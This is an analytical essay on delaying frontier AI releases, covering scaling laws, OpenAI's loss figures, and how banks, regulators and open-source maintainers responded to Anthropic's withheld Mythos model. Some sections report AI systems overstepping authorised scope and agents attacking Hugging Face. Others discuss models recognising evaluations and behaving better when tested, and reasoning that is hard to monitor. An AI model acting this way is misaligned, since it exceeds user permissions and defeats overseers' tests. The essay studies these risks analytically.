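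Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the test doesn't show which of the two models was the better hacker. Long tests also exaggerate small differences, as in the earlier example of a ten-stage attack. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a model needs about a 96% chance of success at each one to complete the whole attack 30% of the time. With a 93% chance at each step, it would complete the attack only 10% of the time and would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten runs. A rival could therefore fail every run one month and match the leader's score the next after improving only slightly.

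Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, and many of the best ones are Chinese. This is compatible with Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Continued training doesn't by itself delay the date when rivals match the withheld model, though it keeps the leader's newest model months ahead. Internal use also leaves defenders less time. A company that spends six weeks testing a model before telling any defenders has used almost half of a three-month lead.

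A leader that slows its training moderately loses its lead gradually. If the leader is *L* months ahead and works at a fraction *s* of its rivals' pace, they catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a three-month lead, a leader working at half its rivals' speed stays ahead for six months, and one working at 90% of their speed stays ahead for two and a half years. If it stops completely, they catch up in three months. The formula assumes that rivals neither slow down themselves nor speed up when they notice a chance to overtake.

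### Whether a delay makes rivals slower

The measured lags come from years in which leading companies usually released their models soon after making them, which helped rivals catch up. If leaders withheld their models for longer, rivals would lose some of that help and might take longer to catch up than the published figures suggest.

The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch makes companies race, lowers safety standards and brings powerful AI sooner. Partly because of this concern, OpenAI spent eight months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It also asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and commercial form, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, or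 if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

OpenAI's forecasting exercise is an unusual case of a developer asking how its own delay would affect its rivals, but the forecasts are weak evidence. OpenAI didn't publish how many forecasters took part or how large an effect they expected, so we can't tell whether a six-month delay would have slowed rivals by a week or by half a year. It then launched GPT-4 without the extra delay, so nobody could check the forecasts. OpenAI itself called the method experimental. It had also learned from recent launches that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect when people can easily try a new capability.

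The forecasts are an even poorer guide to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic publicised the model widely while withholding it from the public. Rivals learned from the announcement that such a model could be built, even if they couldn't buy access to it. To get both effects the forecasters expected, a company would have to delay the model and say less about it. Governments and most defenders would then not get the warning that the delay is supposed to give them.

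## What further training does to capability and to safety

Developers can't tell from growth rates like METR's which new abilities their models will have after a delay, or whether the extra months will make the models safer. They can predict quite accurately how well a model will predict text after further training, but they are much worse at predicting what that improvement will let the model do.

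### The scaling law

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text. A model that always assigned the right token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69.

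Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to train a larger model on less text.

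Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate as they use more compute. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an older model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam. So a developer can make a considerably better model during a delay without buying more chips, if its researchers find a better training method.

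The fitted constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. It had also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

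The advice to increase model size and training data together still held after this correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it also holds even with sizeable errors in the original study's data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a loss of 1.974. With ten times the compute, a developer could train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 1.921, less than 3% lower. The part of the loss above the floor of 1.817 would fall by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, which better indicates how much the model has learned.

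Liu and Gore (2026) get almost the same answer from theory in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that basic features of current networks determine the exponents. With the best mix of model size and data, the loss above the floor would then fall in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it would take 64 times as much compute. Better data or a better design would instead lower this loss by a constant factor, and a 10% cut would have the same effect as almost doubling compute. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

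The regularity is useful in practice, whatever its cause. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. These formulas apply to a developer that wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers instead train smaller models for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run.

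### What appeared at each level

Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for common limits on AI development came with figures that companies usually keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they give the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code held out of training. The middle column below shows each figure converted into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

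| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Strong ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

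The changes in the middle column look small compared with those on the right, which include the sudden run of mathematical results that made Pachocki worry about similar leaps in pretraining research.

The figures also fell much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, described how this could become a feedback loop, in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. A company that keeps using a withheld model for research is running that loop during the delay.

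### Nobody knows which ability comes next

Pachocki expects major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. It wasn't clear beforehand where the earlier abilities would appear, either. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger statement from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

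The average loss gives little warning of a dangerous new skill because the skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 in the test text depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of security flaw. A model that can't do this gives the right token a 10% chance, and a model that has mastered it gives 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002. A developer watching the average wouldn't notice the change, although the new model can break into systems that the old one couldn't.

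A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* similarly explains the smooth curve as the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves suddenly and then levels off. Because they improve at different times, the total looks steady. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is somewhat related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

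This is a serious problem for a policy of continuing to train models while institutions prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer works because defenders know which capability is coming. In the spring of 2026, Glasswing partners could look for software flaws because Anthropic had a model that found them. Nobody can give a hospital or a regulator similar warning about a model at 0.69. If a developer spends a six-month delay training such a model and then releases it, institutions will have spent those six months preparing for the previous model. A developer that releases the older model instead avoids this problem, because it can study that model's abilities throughout the delay and tell people about them.

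New abilities don't always come as a complete surprise. The title of the LessWrong post refers to an argument that many abilities seem sudden only because tests give no credit for partial success. In the earlier example of a ten-stage attack, a test that recorded how many stages each model completed would have shown steady progress long before the first complete success. Such tests help with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. Some preparations, such as keeping backups and practising how to run a hospital when its computers fail, help against almost any danger. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* describes how developers often find out what a model can do only after they have built it.

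Developers may not find out straight away what a model can do. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was already good at reasoning step by step in early 2023, and this led OpenAI to the training methods that later produced its reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so GPT-4's full potential wasn't obvious to its own developer for a year and a half. Freezing a model gives people time to study it, but doesn't guarantee that they will find everything it can do, particularly if someone later trains it further.

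### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI's test data is code, which suits its goal of automating programming, but the company concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of its older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the returns to AI computing power, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens.

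Such a change could matter a lot. Suppose the old method divides a passage into 300 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 273. If a new method divides the same passage into 285 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 0.96 per token. That increase of 0.05 is larger than the difference between 0.80 and 0.76. If OpenAI didn't correct for it, the change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, and the real curve would be less flat in the middle than the published one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may need to report the loss per byte of text, which would avoid the problem.

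Microsoft is the only other company to have published a comparable figure. It used OpenAI's test data, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, but he thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until at least 14 December because of its recent stock-market listing. For now, outsiders can't place Anthropic's withheld models on this scale.

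Nobody knows the floor for loss on OpenAI's code, so it is hard to say how soon a developer will reach the next level. If Liu and Gore's sixth-root rule applies, a company that wants to cut its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 needs the equivalent of 3 times as much compute if the floor is 0.4, about 5 times as much if it is 0.5, and about 17 times as much if it is 0.6. A company that could manage a threefold increase within a few months might need a new generation of data centres for a seventeenfold one. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller and smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so a limit may be closer than it looks on the graph.

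The measure's most important limitation is still that it leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's index began rising faster around the time companies turned to these methods. Mowshowitz adds that a correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't show that one caused the other, because nearly everything about the models has been improving together.

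Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In 2025 Pachocki said that reasoning models are "rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights* reported this alongside research suggesting that reasoning training adds no new abilities and only helps models apply existing knowledge. The answer makes little practical difference to a hospital whose network is under attack, because an ability that a model can't use reliably does much less harm than one it can use every time. A company that has stopped pretraining can still make an unreliable ability reliable with a few months of reinforcement learning.

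### Eight months of work on GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-documented case of a wait that made a model safer. OpenAI had finished pretraining it by August 2022 and spent eight months on safety research and testing before releasing it the following March. Outside experts tried to get dangerous answers out of it, and OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests and to stop refusing harmless ones.

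OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 also followed the company's policies 29% more often when people asked about sensitive matters such as medical advice or self-harm.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also shows that the model hardly became more capable in that time. On the multiple-choice questions from a set of exams, it averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. This case is therefore very close to that of the frozen model, where the gap between capability and preparedness can only shrink while the developer waits.

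This evidence is imperfect, partly because OpenAI ran the tests itself. GPT-3.5 was also a different and weaker model, so part of the improvement may have come from GPT-4's better understanding of what people were asking for. Users could still get around the refusals with carefully written prompts. Post-training also made GPT-4's stated confidence, which had been a good guide to whether an answer was right, less reliable. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the public would have been safer with the August 2022 model.

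A developer may not be able to repeat this today. In 2022, post-training mostly changed how a model behaved, and pretraining determined what it could do. Reinforcement learning is now also a main source of capability, so the same months of work, and sometimes the same training runs, can make a model both better behaved and more dangerous. When a company says it spent three extra months on a model before release, outsiders need to know what the company rewarded the model for in that time.

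### Automated safety research

Developers can now also argue for continuing to train because better models can do safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, had reduced ten alignment failures in its models. A company that had stopped training two years earlier wouldn't have had these systems. If they can do in a week what takes a human team months, a delay of a given length allows much more safety research than it did in 2022.

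This is encouraging, but somebody had already identified these failures and could measure them. An automated researcher can try hundreds of changes and keep those that lower the measured rate. It can't do this for a failure that no test detects, and some of the most worrying failures in 2026, such as those of OpenAI's long-running model, were of that kind. A lower measured rate may also mean the model has learned to pass the test.

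The same abilities are also useful for capability research. A model that can design an experiment to reduce deception can probably design one to improve hacking, and the company chooses how to divide the model's time between the two. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives safety work only a short head start.

Further training can offset the gains from safety work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's models would cause 100 incidents a month if released today, and that safety work reduces the chance of an incident in any given task by 20% a month. After four months, the models would cause 41 incidents a month if the company had not trained them further, 82 if training had doubled the amount of risky work they take on, and 164 if it had quadrupled that amount. With the same safety work, the public would be much better off than with a release today in the first case, but worse off in the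 last. The doubling and quadrupling match how much METR's time horizon would grow in four months at its ordinary rate and at twice that rate, though nobody knows whether risky work grows in step with it.

### The model that got worse

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, is the clearest public example of further training making a model less fit for release. OpenAI had begun releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. According to reports based on a Wall Street Journal story, the newer model was more persistent, and in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

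These two changes are probably related. A persistent model keeps trying when something goes wrong, which is what customers want from an agent that works for hours without help. If a test fails, it looks for another way to make the program work. But a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle and look for a way around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like this when they faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly. A developer can reward both persistence and respect for permissions, but it has to recognise every case where the two conflict, and long tasks produce many more of these cases.

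A supporter of further training could reply that the system worked. OpenAI tested the model, found a fault that Altman considered slight, and still didn't release it. Outsiders were testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year, so OpenAI presumably thought it had fixed or contained the problem. That is a fair reply as far as customers are concerned, but a few more weeks of training can still undo earlier safety work, and a developer can't assume its newest model is its safest. If OpenAI had promised in August to release whatever was newest in October, the public would have waited for a worse model than the one it already had.

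### When the tests become less reliable

OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed it during a test. Further training may make models less likely to show such faults in tests, since a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would for a customer. In one OpenAI training run, the measured rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6%.

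Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the developer measures a failure rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6% of them, the developer measures 4.0%. The measured failure rate is almost a fifth lower, even though the model behaves the same way with customers.

An error of that size wouldn't by itself hide a dangerous model. The danger is greater if the model recognises some kinds of test more easily than others. An invitation to steal its own weights, for example, is easier to recognise as a test than a routine programming task, which looks much the same in a test as in real work. A model that recognised 20% of tests overall might recognise nearly all of the ones about catastrophic behaviour, and the developer would then learn almost nothing from those tests. The same doubt applies to the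 apparent progress in Anthropic's simulated break-in, where the newer models had produced statements that the environment wasn't real.

Developers can partly check for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the model writes that it is probably in a test, a monitor can flag the case. This works only while the written reasoning is an accurate and readable record of how the model decides, a property researchers call monitorability. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of earlier models. To the extent that researchers detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning, a model with less readable reasoning will seem less aware than it is, so a figure of 20.6% could be too low.

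Training a model to stop showing signs that it knows it is being tested is probably a bad solution. A model penalised for writing about being tested may stop writing about it while still noticing. Developers can instead make tests more realistic or replace them with records of real work, and they can look for signs of awareness inside the network as well as in its writing. This work takes time, which is a reason to delay release. But if the company trains a more perceptive model during the delay, that model may recognise the new tests too, and the company may have to start again.

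The awareness figure and Astra's reasoning weaken the assumption behind Bostrom's long pauses that people know more about a system's safety the longer they work on it. This is probably true of one system that stays the same, but it may not be true of a series of systems if each is better than the last at recognising a test. Neither finding shows that a model has deceived its developer in order to get released. The evidence also comes from only one training run, and evaluation awareness might fall in another.

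### Two models, two schedules

During a delay, a developer can set aside one version of a model, spend the extra months on its safety, and then release it, while training a separate successor. Reinforcement learning for safety can continue on the version set aside, as it did with GPT-4, provided someone checks that the model's dangerous abilities haven't grown. The public then gets a model that people have studied for months, and the untested successor stays inside the company, where its use still carries risks.

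This is difficult because both models need the same safety researchers and computing power. Staff who understand evaluation awareness will be under pressure to work on the successor, where the problem is worse and the commercial stakes are higher. Customers may also lose interest in a model that is several months old if rivals offer something newer, which gives the company a reason to release the successor instead.

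Anthropic followed only part of this plan with Mythos Preview. It studied the model for months with selected partners, but then released a different model, Fable 5, to the public. Its findings about Mythos Preview were useful only as far as the two models behaved alike, and it had much less time to find out where they differed.

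## What governments, firms and defenders did with the time

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly to give others time to prepare, and the months after April 2026 are the best available test of whether they do. The evidence is clearest for software security, because Anthropic published its counts and outsiders have argued over them.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic reported on 22 May that most of the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in version 148.

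These totals depend on what Anthropic and its partners report. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, the fix doesn't appear in any public count, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, an article for the German site KIberblick. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) later said that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws, a figure that also comes only from the company.

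Outsiders can check more of the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this code itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
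|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650 new ones a month. At that pace of fixes, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

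This exaggerates the problem, because not every report needs a patch and many of the reports were fairly recent. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of them will be wrong. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May give a fairer measure. Their maintainers had more than five months to respond, longer than the 90 days that software companies conventionally allow before a flaw's details are published. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in this group, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch in November. The real figure could be somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found many duplicates among its reports.

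In May Anthropic said that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But by then they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average was calculated after two months and leaves out any flaw that takes longer to fix, so it probably covers mostly the easy ones.

Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. So six weeks after Anthropic announced the model, the bottleneck had already moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them.

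Firms that repaired their own code went much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws with the help of Opus 4.7, a weaker, public model. That was more than 20 times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing code they owned, while an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer. The two sets of flaws may also differ in severity.

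### Why the counts disagree

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks Anthropic's Glasswing programme has failed. The researcher Patrick Garrity counted 202 fixes in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and only 217 by November, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers seemed to have fixed just 15 flaws between the two counts, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more.

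Cornelißen compared these numbers with Anthropic's. The 217 are the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, so the larger number is probably the better measure of progress. Cornelißen also found that Anthropic's claim to be right 94.2% of the time applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. That percentage counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as correct.

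VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this to mean that the company overstated the danger, but it could also mean that the fixes came in time. The count could be low in either case, because attackers never use most published flaws, and Anthropic gives them a late start by keeping the details of a flaw private until its disclosure window closes.

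### Too much work for the maintainers

Anthropic's vulnerability reports are much more useful to some projects than to others. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 reports on it weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The other nine were awaiting a verdict. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, as saying Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. According to the same article, professional testers rejected only one of 97 serious findings from 48 projects, though 11 duplicated other findings or known issues.

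Both experiences could be typical. Suppose a scanner finds every real flaw in a project but also raises ten false alarms. In a project with 90 real flaws, 90% of its reports are correct. In a project where people have already found all but five, only a third are correct. More careful maintainers may therefore get a larger share of false alarms.

Cornelißen writes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can also read the reports.

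Anthropic's own reviewers couldn't keep up, so its main response was OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October that sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them. Help Net Security reports that the company intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects run by a single overworked volunteer probably need the most help but are the least able to use the service.

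In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can help people write and test patches but don't pay volunteers to review them. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations.

### Patches still have to be installed

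Anthropic counts a flaw as patched on its dashboard once a maintainer releases a fix, and warns there that people may not have installed it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, anticipated this problem in its guide for security teams, updated on 16 April, within ten days of the Mythos announcement. It predicted that the number of patches would overwhelm the teams, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

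A patch can increase the danger for anyone who installs it late, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to test and install an update. If attackers take 30 days to turn the patch into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If an AI model cuts that to two days, the hospital is exposed for 58. The analyst firm Gartner warned that the time between patch and attack had collapsed, as reported in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

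A developer that withholds a model until maintainers have written patches may release it at the worst moment, when attackers can study the patches and many users haven't installed them. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic to have kept the strongest cyber abilities restricted after it released Fable 5 in June.

Patching also has limits. IT Brew cites a 2025 Verizon report in which about one in five security incidents, excluding errors and misuse by insiders, began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping detailed logs.

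### An announcement was enough to get attention

Regulators reacted to Mythos within days, although hardly anyone could use it. The Trump administration told bank executives to take the model seriously and use it to look for weaknesses, and Wall Street banks began testing it, according to the Greek business site Insider. The Bank of Canada met banks to discuss the risks, and the Bank of England put the model on the agenda of a group that handles threats to the financial system.

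On 22 April, about two weeks after the announcement, the co-chairs of that group declared that the British financial sector "is prepared", according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. This was perhaps too confident. By May, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* was warning that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed. It told firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, fix flaws faster and check their suppliers. A footnote said the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.

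In May, the European Central Bank (ECB) urged banks to fix flaws faster, when US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. In a letter on 7 July, it gave banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that the letter went to the 110 banks the ECB supervises directly. They include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026). To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk survey from September to the following February.

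Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. In November, British regulators published a set of non-binding practices for AI cyber risk, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

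This attention doesn't show that the delay made anyone safer. The ECB's letter arrived four weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, and the banks' plans were due nearly five months after the release. A plan to replace an old computer system doesn't protect a bank until the bank carries it out. InfoCom reports that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, although it could compare their plans and intervene where it found gaps.

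The supervisors acted quickly because they already had the authority and knew whom to contact. The US government tried to create something new and had more trouble. In May, President Trump was expected to sign an order to set up a government system for sharing AI-discovered flaws with critical institutions before the public got the models that had found them. The order was postponed at the last minute, reportedly because of objections from the technology industry and Trump himself, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The system would have helped defenders outside Glasswing, most of whom had no other way to learn what the model had found.

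### Who got early access

Euro zone banks were still excluded from Mythos in July, CNA reported, while the ECB was telling them to prepare for it. Without the model, they could still do much of what the ECB asked, such as protecting systems connected to the internet and practising how to recover from an attack. But they couldn't use Mythos to check their own software, as Wall Street banks had been doing since April. Anthropic says the model helped staff at one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

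Outsiders also learned less from early access than they could have. Partners' agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality protections, which the company says the partners requested. ITPro reported that Anthropic confirmed only in May that partners could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public. By then, about a month of the delay had passed.

Anthropic widened access in August by letting enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, which makes it much harder to request an attack. This looks better than limiting access to 200 trusted organisations or opening it to the whole public. But customers had to wait four and a half months after the announcement, and people have to approve every patch.

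### The speed of law

Legislatures work far more slowly than supervisors. The table shows how long after the Mythos announcement on 7 April 2026 each measure took or will take effect.

| Measure | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
| White House accord with six technology companies | 29 September 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
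| ECB deadline for banks' plans | 31 October 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | Nearly 9 months |
| EU duties for the first group of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 20 months |
| Illinois requires audits of AI developers | From 2028 | At least 21 months |
| EU duties for the second group | 2 August 2028 | 28 months |

Even this makes lawmaking look faster than it is, because legislators had started work on several of these laws long before anyone had heard of Mythos. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the postponement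 has little to do with hacking. But it delayed the duties due in August 2026 by 16 months, more than seven times as long as Anthropic took between announcing Mythos and releasing Fable 5.

The White House accord was much quicker because it isn't a law. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. At the start of December, New York's law was a month away, and Amodei had just published his principles for new legislation.

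Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* estimates that governments' recent steps on AI are at least a year behind the technology, and notes that Congress can take several years to act. Amodei also defends not pushing for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and he thinks a law written then might have required pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results.

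If Amodei is right, lawmakers can't write a good law until a danger is clear, and by then they have too little time to pass it. A delay of a few months doesn't solve this. It would help more if a law already gave some agency the power to act when a new danger appeared, as the ECB could. The delay would then only have to be long enough for officials to use that power, although a power that broad can also be misused, as critics of the Fable order complained.

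### Biology

Defending people against biological weapons takes much longer than patching software. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 are about 2% of that. Emergencies speed this up. Regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but governments then had to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

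Biology also has no close equivalent to a list of software flaws. Mozilla can use a model to find exactly which line of Firefox to change, then protect most users within days through an automatic update. Nobody finds and fixes flaws in the human body this way, and vaccine developers can do little about a particular pathogen until someone has identified it.

A short delay can still help with defences that work against many pathogens, such as the protective equipment and DNA screening on Toner's list. The companies that sell synthetic DNA are the obvious choice to run the screening. Amodei adds that faster approval of medicines may help biodefence, but regulators would first have to change their procedures.

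Refusals partly make up for this, because they hinder defenders less in biology than in software. A maintainer who asks a model to break into their own program makes the same request as an attacker, so a model that refuses the attacker also refuses the maintainer. Most people fighting a disease don't need instructions for making it more dangerous. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* says that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take staff up to a day. Vaccine experts have also used Claude to compare proposals for vaccine candidates. A company could refuse every request to make a virus more contagious and still allow both uses, though scientists who study how pathogens become more dangerous would lose more help.

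A developer can therefore keep strict refusals on biology in place for years while releasing the model's other capabilities. This works only while attackers have nothing better to use. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and anyone who downloads one can try to train the refusals away. If such a model became good enough to help with a biological weapon, a vaccine programme begun when the leading company first noticed the ability would still have years to go.

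### How slowly ordinary firms gain experience

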